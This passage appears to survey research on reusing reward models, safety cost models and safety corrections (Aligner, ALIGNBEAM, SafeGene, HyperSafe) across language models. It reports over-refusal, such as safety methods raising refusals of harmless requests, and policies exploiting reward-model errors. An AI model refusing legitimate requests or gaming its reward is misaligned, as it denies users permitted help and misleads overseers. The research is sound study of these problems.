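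The base model also affects which values a reward model favors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten leading reward models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as requests to name the best or worst thing ever. Reward models built from Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success", relatively high, and those built from Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. For the greatest thing ever, the Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

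Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models. It also appeared, and persisted, when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. A developer who reuses a reward model may therefore also pass on preferences that nobody put in the preference data. However, one-word answers are far from ordinary use, and preferring "freedom" over "love" is not a safety failure.

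*RewardBench 2* gives a more direct figure for safety. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting models on the same combined data and reported the best one for each starting model. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had the highest overall score (73.3) but the lowest safety score (79.8). The one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2 overall and 89.8 on safety. A developer choosing a safety evaluator from this group by overall average would have picked the one with the lowest safety score.

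### Why one reward model can be a good teacher for one policy only

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why a reward model may train one policy well and another poorly. If nearly all the responses a policy writes get the same score, reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from them, even if the reward model ranks every possible response correctly.

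They measure this with the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time that training needs to raise the expected true reward by an amount $\gamma$. Their first theorem states that

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big),$$

where $x$ is a training prompt, $\pi$ is the policy at the start of training, and $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which tells training how to change the network, shrinks with the variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot recover quickly.

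Suppose a reward model scores refusals of a harmful request 0.9 and compliant responses 0.1. If a policy refuses with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $0.8^2\,p(1-p)$. This is 0.16 for a policy that refuses half the time and 0.0063 for one that refuses 1% of the time. If all the training prompts are like this, the term in the theorem is $(0.16/0.0063)^{1/3} \approx 2.9$ times larger for the second policy. The theorem gives a lower bound on training time, and its hidden factors also depend on the network, so the actual difference could be much greater.

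Many training methods compare a small group of responses to the same prompt. With eight responses per group, the policy that refuses 1% of the time produces no refusals in 92% of groups. Every response in those groups scores 0.1, so comparing them provides no information. For the policy that refuses half the time, all eight responses refuse or none do in only 0.8% of groups.

A different reward model could suit the reluctant refuser better. Suppose that half of each policy's compliant responses include a warning, and that a second reward model gives these 0.3 instead of 0.1. The variances are then:

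| | Policy refuses 50% | Policy refuses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal 0.9, all compliance 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.006 |
| Refusal 0.9, compliance with warning 0.3, without 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.015 |

The original scores vary more under the first policy, while the graded scores vary more under the second. Razin and colleagues prove a stronger version of this in a simplified setting where the policy has a separate adjustable number for every response. They construct two reward models and two groups of starting policies where each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. The construction gives a high reward to a single response that only one of the groups has a realistic chance of writing.

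Close scores are not a problem for best-of-N selection, which uses only their order. With a perfectly accurate reward model, it always picks the best of the sampled responses. But it can pick only from what the policy produces. If a policy refuses 1% of the time, a set of 16 responses has only about a 15% chance of including a refusal.

### Experiments on variance and accuracy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used scores from a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between Pythia's own responses and comparisons between other models' responses. They also created a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order.

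Pythia improved much more slowly with this perfect reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first few epochs (passes over the prompts), an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy on Pythia's own responses, the correlation was −0.28, which was negative partly because the perfect model had been deliberately handicapped. In longer runs, policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving earlier and could get worse.

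A reward model trained entirely on comparisons of Pythia's responses had a variance of 0.63 on that policy, while one trained entirely on other models' responses had a variance of 0.31. The second is like a reused reward model, since it was not trained on responses from the policy it has to train. It was also less accurate on Pythia's responses, at 58.7% compared with 66.0%.

Razin and colleagues then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, two of them built from Gemma. The reward model that raised true reward the most varied by policy. One of the Gemma reward models had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it did not produce the largest gains in true reward because it was inaccurate. A developer considering reusing a reward model therefore has to check both its variance and its accuracy on the new policy.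 Variance can be calculated from just a sample of responses and their scores, but checking accuracy requires labels.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the most accurate evaluator is not always the best one for training. Its reward models are language models that write out a verdict, and it compares specially trained ones with off-the-shelf ones. The reward models and the policy each have 4 billion parameters. When the reward models gave only an answer, training them raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961. When they reasoned first, the trained reward model produced the better policy only if the policy's training stopped in time. That policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy with the off-the-shelf reward model.

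### Evidence for reuse

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve models that write in another. They tested summarization in six languages and open-ended conversation in three. In the best case, human judges preferred the resulting model to the version without this step in more than 70% of comparisons. For summaries, the method worked with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

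A reward model trained in a foreign language sometimes worked better than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because a foreign reward model is harder to exploit. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use them, but an English policy rarely writes them. Simple word counts predicted a reward model's scores slightly better when it judged text in its own language ($R^2$ of 0.65 compared with 0.63), which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

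These results conflict less with those of Malik and colleagues than they first seem to. For each task, Wu and colleagues built the policies and reward models from the same multilingual base model, with only supervised fine-tuning in between, so the underlying network stayed mostly the same when the language changed. By contrast, the Llama reward models in *RewardBench 2* judged the right language and prompts but came from a model with different post-training.

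Reuse across model families also worked in *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025). Several copies of a small language model work on a problem in different roles and pass messages to one another. A process reward model, which scores intermediate steps as well as final answers, rates each possible message, and a search algorithm follows the promising ones. Yazdani and colleagues trained the reward model on messages from Qwen2.5 1.5B agents, then used it unchanged with Llama 3.2 3B agents.

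On four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and logic, the search with this reward model was 8.7 to 13.0 percentage points more accurate than a search guided by the agents' own probabilities. With the original Qwen agents, the gain was 9.0 to 20.4 points. Accuracy also fell when a reward model trained on one dataset was used on a related one. It was 5.8 points lower on average than with a reward model trained on the matching dataset, but still 7.6 points higher than with the agents' own probabilities.

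The cross-family result is surprising because this reward model is a critic, trained to estimate how likely the Qwen agents are to go on to a correct answer. But the search only has to rank messages sent from the same point, and an arithmetic mistake probably hurts any agent that continues from it. By contrast, the reused critic failed at the ledge because the engineer compared its estimate with a fixed limit. Yazdani and colleagues used their reward model only for search, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained on it would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

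### Borrowing several imperfect reward models

A developer with several old reward models may not know which of them suits a new task. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use them without assuming that any is reliable. Its method first finds an optimal policy for each old reward model. As the new policy trains, people compare its responses with those from the old models' policies. The algorithm collects more data from whichever policy wins most often, and once none of the old models' policies beats the new one, it continues with ordinary training on human feedback.

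The theory relies on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\beta$ be the strength of this penalty, $R$ the largest possible reward, and $J$ the expected reward minus the penalty. Data from a policy $\pi$ then cover the best policy $\pi^*$ with a coefficient of at most

$$C \le 1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa(x)=\frac{(x-1)^2}{x-1-\log x}.$$

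$C$ is the coverage measure from off-policy evaluation, where 1 is perfect. The formula means that a good policy is automatically a good source of data about the best one. With $R=1$, $\beta=1$ and a policy that is 0.1 short of the best, $C$ is at most 1.9. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 490 million, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

In theory, the method benefits early on from the best of the old reward models and later from the new data, so the old models' errors do not limit the final policy. A small practical test trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to summarize news, using a reward model in place of human judges. For safety, the method's main attraction is that it never treats an old reward model as the final authority, but it requires people to keep comparing responses.

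### The Safe RLHF cost model on new models

The work on reuse so far mostly concerns general quality. The closest thing to a reusable safety component for language models is the cost model that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) published with *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness and trained one network on each. The helpfulness network is an ordinary reward model. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as harmful ($s=+1$) or harmless ($s=-1$), and its training minimizes

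$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair. The first term ranks the two responses, as in any reward model. The other terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. This gives the score a meaningful zero, so a developer can hold it against a limit.

Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models in each of three rounds instead of relying on one cost model. They started from Alpaca-7B and called the resulting policy Beaver. In each round, they collected responses from the current model, had people label them, and trained the new reward and cost models on these labels. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. Retraining each round would make sense if reward and cost models were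 reliable only on responses similar to those they were trained on.

Other researchers have since used the published models on policies that were not involved in producing them. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applied the first-round cost model to a separately fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same cost model to train Alpaca-7B and the newer Llama 3.2 3B, and report better safety than strong competing methods. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) used the companion helpfulness model, without training it further, on Qwen1.5, Phi-3 and Llama 3 models.

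The cost model can also help choose and judge responses. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) used a Safe RLHF cost model to guide the responses of two models, the unsafe Alpaca-7B and the safety-trained third version of Beaver, without retraining them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) used the Safe RLHF cost model to judge how harmless other models' responses were.

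Reuse is common, but these studies used the cost model as a tool and did not set out to test whether it still works with a different language model. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for part of their evaluation. If their policies had learned to exploit its errors, that part of the evaluation would have counted the exploits as safe responses.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. It shows harmless responses that the Safe RLHF cost model rated as unsafe, apparently because of certain words, and trains a replacement that rated them as safe. It also objects that the original model must give one of two harmless responses a higher cost, but this objection is weaker because the loss above allows both costs to stay below zero. The misjudged responses are a few chosen examples, so they cannot show how often such errors occur or whether they become more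 common with a new policy.

Even a cost model that scores every response correctly doesn't determine what limit to set on the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which builds on the Safe RLHF code, sets the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. The Llama model already had a low expected cost, so a strict limit was feasible, while Qwen needed a looser one. If zero separates harmless from harmful, as it does in Safe RLHF, the limit for Qwen allows an average on the harmful side. The third view predicts this difficulty in setting a limit.

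Peng and colleagues point out that very harmless responses can also offset harmful ones in the average. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. In one experiment, a model met the limit on average while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Their method therefore penalizes every response with a cost above zero and gives no credit for costs below it. Models then don't need separate limits, but the method depends more on the cost model placing zero correctly.

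### An experiment that would settle it

Most of the careful comparisons measure general quality, not safety. *RewardBench 2* includes no safety test among its seven tests for selection, and it reports its training results as a single average over nine tasks. The safety studies lack the necessary comparison between a reused cost model and one trained for the new policy.

Researchers could start with three models from different lineages and one set of human harm labels. They would build a cost model from each, then train each of the three original models as a policy with every cost model, which takes nine runs. In three more runs, each policy would train with a cost model from its own lineage, built from the same number of labels but on that policy's own responses. If each run used as much compute as the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the twelve runs would take about 9,200 GPU-hours, a sixth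 of what their whole project used.

If harm depends only on the text and the cost models have learned to recognize it, all twelve policies should end up about equally safe. If a cost model has to learn from the new policy's responses, the three extra runs should do best. If the network matters even when the data are the same, policies should do better with a cost model from their own lineage, as Tulu did.

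The researchers should choose harmful prompts that every language model initially refuses between 20% and 80% of the time, so that reward variance does not determine the result. People should judge the final responses, since a cost model's scores would not reveal its own errors, and training should continue well past the point where each policy looks best. The researchers should also use the same cost models to select among 16 responses from each untrained policy. If the cost models work well for selection but badly for training, developers could still reuse them to screen responses, even if each new language model needed its own cost model for training.

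## Can a safety correction be moved between language models?

A cost model only scores a new model's responses, whereas a safety correction changes them. It can rewrite the finished text, shift the probabilities of the next words, or add something to the network. Each of these methods requires more access to the new model than the one before.

### Rewriting the answer

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small language model to correct the answers of other models. They gathered 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and left an answer alone if it already met them. Training minimizes

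$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the corrector, $x$ the question, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the corrected one. The model that wrote $y_o$ appears only through its text, so the developer doesn't need its weights or probabilities. The corrector first practices copying answers unchanged, which improved the final results, and then learns to make corrections. In use, the other model answers first, and the corrector reads the question and the answer and writes the final version.

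Ji and colleagues applied the same corrector to 11 models. Its 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8% on two sets of harmful questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. The relevant average gain in helpfulness is 21.9%, which matches the results on those two sets. The paper also gives an average of 68.9%, but that figure matches the results on tests of empathy and dialogue summaries.

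The corrector had been trained on text from most of the 11 models. Six had written original answers for its training data, and two had written corrections. The table shows how much harmlessness improved for some of the models.

| Model | Part in the training data | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Original answers | 47.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Original answers | 10.3% | 28.6% |
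| GPT-4 | Corrections | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | Corrections | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude 2 | None | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Beaver-7B | None | 12.0% | 6.0% |

The correction improved all three models that had not contributed to the data, so it did carry over. The size of the gain seems to depend more on how much there was to correct than on whether the model contributed data. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained the most. Llama2-70B-Chat was already cautious and gained little, and on HarmfulQA the corrector also made it 6.6% less helpful.

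Training a corrector takes no more resources for a large model than for a small one. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Ji and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning from human feedback takes 22.5 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter corrector. But with a corrector, the system has to write every answer twice, and the user waits for the first version to finish before the second begins.

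*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects a large model's answer one sentence at a time. The large model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the large model continues from the corrected text, so a dangerous opening no longer shapes the rest of the answer. A smaller corrector can also do more this way, because the large model still writes most of the content. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector, Llama2-70B-Chat improved by up to 36.0% in harmlessness and 41.2% in helpfulness. Beyond a certain number of corrected sentences, helpfulness declined because the answers became too long, while harmlessness generally kept rising. Llama2-70B-Chat had supplied sentences for the training data, so this result does not show that the corrector works on an unfamiliar model.

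### Mixing next-word probabilities

A developer who can see a model's next-word probabilities can intervene before it has written anything. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, combine the probabilities of a specialist, such as a model fine-tuned on medical text, with those of a small safety-trained model called the anchor. Earlier methods of this kind required both models to have the same vocabulary. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model family has its own numbered list of them. Token 500 in one list may be "the" and in another "ing", so adding up probabilities by number would be meaningless. ALIGNBEAM matches tokens by their text instead:

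1. The anchor reads the prompt and gives its 50 most probable next tokens.
2. The program converts each of these to text and looks the text up in the specialist's vocabulary. If it is a single token there, the program gives it the score $\alpha\,p_{\text{anchor}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{specialist}}$. For models from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens break into several pieces, and the default version drops these.
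3. The three tokens with the highest scores become three possible openings.
4. The program extends each opening by five more tokens in the same way, always taking the highest score.
5. The specialist completes all three answers alone. A small language model rates them for harm, and the program returns the safest.

Suppose that, for a harmful prompt, the anchor assigns a probability of 0.8 to "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and 0.1 to "Sure", while the specialist assigns them 0.1 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "I" scores 0.45 and "Sure" scores 0.40, so the top-scoring answer starts with "I" and will probably continue as a refusal.

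A few mixed tokens are enough because a model that has begun to refuse usually keeps refusing. In a test with $\alpha = 0.85$, Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. Choosing among openings raised this to 30.4%, and mixing three tokens raised it to 92.7%. After six mixed tokens, a model specialized in mathematics began with a refusal but then answered the harmful request anyway, so Chawla and colleagues mixed 20 tokens for that model.

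The correction was tested on five specialist or base models, four of which have a different vocabulary from the anchor. Average refusals on AdvBench rose from 38.1% to 91.5%, counting as a refusal any answer that contains one of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "illegal". The benchmark's own judge gives a smaller improvement, from 66.5% harmless answers to 97.2%, partly because it counts incoherent answers as harmless and the unprotected models wrote many of those. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide the request in longer text, average refusals rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. The finance model's refusals on those prompts fell from 42.7% to 33.2%, and the judge also rated slightly fewer of its answers harmless.

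The anchor's tendency to refuse harmless requests also transfers. On XSTest, which measures this tendency, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. The next table compares ALIGNBEAM with simpler methods on the same model. The last two columns show refusals of harmless requests.

| Protection | AdvBench | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
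| Fixed opening words | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

Llama Guard, a separate classifier, blocked more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Forcing every answer to start with the same words worked almost as well as ALIGNBEAM and needed no anchor. Chawla and colleagues also replaced the anchor with a version without safety training and found that searching over several openings accounts for about half of the gain. Only part of the reported improvement therefore comes from another model's safety training.

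Generating an answer takes about twice as much computation with one opening and five times as much with three. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points, but Chawla and colleagues measured this drop with one opening, while they used three for most of the safety results.

### Adding weights

Changing the weights adds little or nothing to the cost of each answer. SafeGene, the adapter method of Wang and colleagues, has three stages:

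1. *Distill.* Take a safe model and a deliberately degraded copy of it. Freeze the copy and attach a small trainable adapter to every layer. Train the adapters so that the copy answers harmful prompts as the safe model does and still handles ordinary prompts well.
2. *Select.* For each layer $\ell$, measure the average size of the activations on harmful prompts, $\mu_h$, and on ordinary prompts, $\mu_b$. Keep the layers with the largest values of $\mu_h - \gamma\mu_b$, where $\gamma$ sets how strongly activity on ordinary prompts counts against a layer.
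3. *Refit.* Add the kept adapters to a newly fine-tuned model, each multiplied by a strength $\alpha_\ell$. Start every $\alpha_\ell$ at 1 and adjust it on a few examples, with a penalty for moving away from 1.

In the third stage, the weights of a layer become

$$W_\ell + \alpha_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell ,$$

and only $\alpha_\ell$ is trainable. The saving is large. An ordinary adapter stores its change as the product of two thin matrices, so for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and a width of 16 it has $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$ trainable numbers.

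Wang and colleagues built one adapter set for each of five models and used it on four fine-tuned versions of that model. The fine-tuning tasks were sorting news, judging the sentiment of reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeGene |
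|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

The adapters lowered the average harmful rate by 11.48 points, more than reversing the 7.70-point rise from fine-tuning, while task accuracy hardly changed. The reduction ranged from 26.0 points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on news, to 2.8 points, for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning had slightly lowered the harmful rate in that Llama case, so there was no increase to reverse. But the adapters also did poorly on Llama-3-8B after sentiment training, which had raised the rate from 36.7% to 43.7%. They lowered it only to 40.4%.

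Fine-tuning had done almost no damage to GLM-4-9B, but the adapters still halved its harmful rate. They therefore push the model toward refusing, in addition to restoring what fine-tuning removed. Wang and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

The best evidence of reuse comes from a test that fixed every adapter strength $\alpha_\ell$ at 1 instead of refitting it to the new model. On BeaverTails, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 49.6% of requests on average. The unadjusted adapters lowered this to about 36.0%, and refitting the strengths lowered it to 34.6%. The adapters therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement without any adjustment to the new model.

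The experiments tested this reuse only on fine-tuned versions of the model that the adapters came from, which is an even narrower range than one architecture. The results don't show whether adapters made for one release would work on the next release with the same architecture, whose weights may have come from a separate training run.

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, move whole layers between models without further training. They take modules from a model trained for safety in English and swap or blend them into models specialized in languages with little training data. The resulting models were less harmful on a multilingual safety benchmark and performed about as well as the language specialists on general tests.

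### Generating a new correction for each model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and attaches a side network with 3–4% as many parameters as the main model. The side network reads the main model's activations on a prompt and outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system refuses. Otherwise the main model answers as usual. The side network is therefore closer to a safety filter than to a change in the model's behavior.

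Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model. They then trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Its input is a fingerprint of the fine-tuned model, obtained by running 50 ordinary prompts and averaging the activations at each layer. For a new fine-tuned model, the developer computes the fingerprint, and the hypernetwork produces a side network in less than a minute. This step requires no harmful examples and no direct training of the side network.

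HyperSafe was tested on 12 fine-tuned versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B that the hypernetwork had not seen in training. Without it, the average rate of harmful responses was between 19% and 31%, depending on the base model and benchmark. With it, the rate was below 1% in every case. Average task accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. Two Llama versions, one trained to sort news and the other on general instructions, each lost about 3.5 points. Since the main model answers every unblocked prompt as before, these losses suggest that the side networks blocked some harmless prompts.

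HyperSafe mainly reuses a hypernetwork, which makes a new correction each time. This is still useful to a developer, because the most demanding work happens once for each base model. But it is weaker evidence that safety knowledge can exist apart from a particular model.

One result supports reusing the side network itself. Aliev and colleagues generated side networks for four Llama models fine-tuned with small adapters, then attached them unchanged to models fine-tuned on the same datasets by updating all the weights. The average harmful rate fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

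It is also unclear how much tailoring the side network to each model contributes to safety. With a fingerprint computed from only 10 prompts, the harmful rate stayed at zero but average accuracy fell, because a poorly fitted side network blocks too many harmless prompts. Without prompts from the model's own task, the harmful rate was still only 0.3%. Tailoring thus seems to matter mostly for letting harmless requests through. The paper does not report a direct test, which would attach one fixed side network to all 12 models.

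The hypernetwork also depends on the variety of models it learned from. When Aliev and colleagues left out the models fine-tuned on general instructions, the harmful rate on new models rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Leaving out the models fine-tuned on mathematics and code, or those fine-tuned on reading and question answering, made little difference. Reward functions failed in a similar way when their training data covered too little.

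*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar side network, but for one fixed base model. As a classifier, it adds less than 1% to the computation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 at recognizing unsafe answers, compared with 0.90 for a separate classifier of the same size and 0.91 for a separate one with 7 billion parameters. The advantage comes from reusing what the main model has already computed.

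A second version of the adapter changes the answer. It computes its own next-word scores, $z_{\text{adapter}}$, and the system samples from

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{adapter}}\big].$$

A developer can change $\lambda$ at any time without retraining, or let the classifier switch the adapter on only for unsafe prompts. With this switch, safety on a benchmark of harmful requests rose by 93%, and the model kept 98% of its score on a general conversation test. The adapter is "disentangled" in the sense that it does not alter the base model, but it still takes that model's activations as input, so a different base model needs a new adapter.

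### Does safety have its own place in the weights?

Two groups looked for a distinct part of a network that safety training changes and did not find one. If such a part existed, developers could protect it during fine-tuning or copy it into another model.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then compared these directions with the weight changes caused by later training on mathematics problems or harmful examples.

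Harmful training and mathematics training moved the weights along these directions to the same extent. If the directions were specific to safety, the harmful training should have moved the weights further along them. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping only the part of each change that lay along these directions. Compared with equally large changes in random directions, the part from mathematics training improved the model's mathematics more, and the part from harmful training made the model more harmful.

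Next they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, but a defense based on such directions would work only if harmfulness fell faster.

A third test looked for a safety region anywhere in the weights. It measures how much the main directions of two changes overlap:

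$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of each change, all at right angles to one another within each matrix. The result is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space overlap by 0.1 on average. Safety training and harmful training affect the same behavior in opposite ways, so one might expect them to overlap most. Instead, the largest overlap was between mathematics and harmful training, or between mathematics and safety training when the safety-trained version had learned only from examples of safe answers.

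The last test applied the same measure to activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for locating the weights responsible for safety. The methods work at different scales, from single weights to whole layers. If a safety region is a property of the model, it should not depend on which harmful questions the researcher uses to find it, so they ran each method on ten datasets. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one.

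For three of the methods, this ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, with one case at 0.01. After the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks were removed, it was at most 0.37 and often below 0.2. An attempt to reproduce the results of the fourth method, which looks for safety layers, failed. In one test, adding a tenth dataset reduced the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from a different source.

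The ratio is a strict measure when there are ten datasets. If each dataset identifies 100 weights, of which 70 are the same every time and 30 are unique to that dataset, the ratio is only $70/(70 + 10 \times 30) = 0.19$, even though 70% of each region is shared. A low ratio therefore doesn't rule out a stable core, but it does show that these methods cannot reliably identify the boundary of one. Li and colleagues say that their findings concern consistency and do not negate the practical benefits some of the methods have shown.

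### Why an added module can still work

These results are a serious problem for defenses that try to shield a safety region, and for any plan to extract safety from one network and insert it into another. SafeGene does not need such a region. If $h$ is the input to a layer, the adapter changes the output from $Wh$ to $Wh + \Delta W h$. It works if $\Delta W h$ leads to a refusal on harmful prompts and does little on ordinary ones. Many different $\Delta W$ could achieve this, and the developer has to find only one, which need not match where the original safety training made its changes.

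The overlap does predict side effects, because an adapter acts on directions that the model also uses for its tasks. Wang and colleagues found almost none, but their four tasks all call for a short answer from a small set of options. A slight disturbance would be easier to see in long answers, code or mathematical reasoning. Wang and colleagues' layer selection may also depend on the prompts they used, as it did for the methods Li and colleagues tested.

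The activation test doesn't rule out a side network either. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 2) and (2, 3), and two ordinary prompts produce (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each pair spans the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, the maximum. But the line where the two numbers are equal separates the harmful pair from the ordinary pair perfectly. A high overlap means that two groups use the same directions, but a classifier may still find a boundary between them. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, even a simple linear classifier on the activations scored 0.90 at recognizing unsafe answers.

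### Choosing between the methods

| | Access to the new model | Work for each new model | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner | Its text | None | A second answer by a smaller model |
| ALIGNBEAM | Its next-word probabilities | None, or a longer mixed opening | 2 to 5 times the computation |
| SafeGene | Its weights, with the same architecture | Refitting one number per layer | None once merged into the weights |
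| HyperSafe | Its activations, with the same base model | 50 prompts and under a minute | A side network of 3–4% of its size |
| Disentangled adapters | Its activations, with the same base model | New adapter for each base model | Under 1% for a classifier |

Text correction is the only one of these methods that a developer can use on another company's model when only its answers are available. For repeated fine-tuning of one open model, SafeGene and HyperSafe take much less compute to run. HyperSafe needs less setup for each new version but a lot at the start, since the developer must first fine-tune 18 models and train 18 side networks for each base model.

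The safety results can't be used to rank the methods. Wang and colleagues and Aliev and colleagues both tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning, on BeaverTails and with the same automatic judge. Wang and colleagues report harmful answers to 40.7% of requests, while Aliev and colleagues report 4.0%. A tenfold difference on an unmodified model must come from the test procedure, such as the choice of prompts or the way of generating answers. The choice of judge matters just as much. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models, Wang and colleagues found a rate of 42.9% with the first judge but 3.3% with a different one, or 80 harmful answers out of 2,400. SafeGene reduced harmful answers according to both judges, and the second judge's count fell to 11.

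The largest gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal. Only Chawla and colleagues ran several tests for it, and they found a substantial increase. The other methods could have a similar problem despite their low rates of harmful responses. Aligner's helpfulness ratings and HyperSafe's task accuracy would fall if a model refused everything, but neither measures whether it refuses legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

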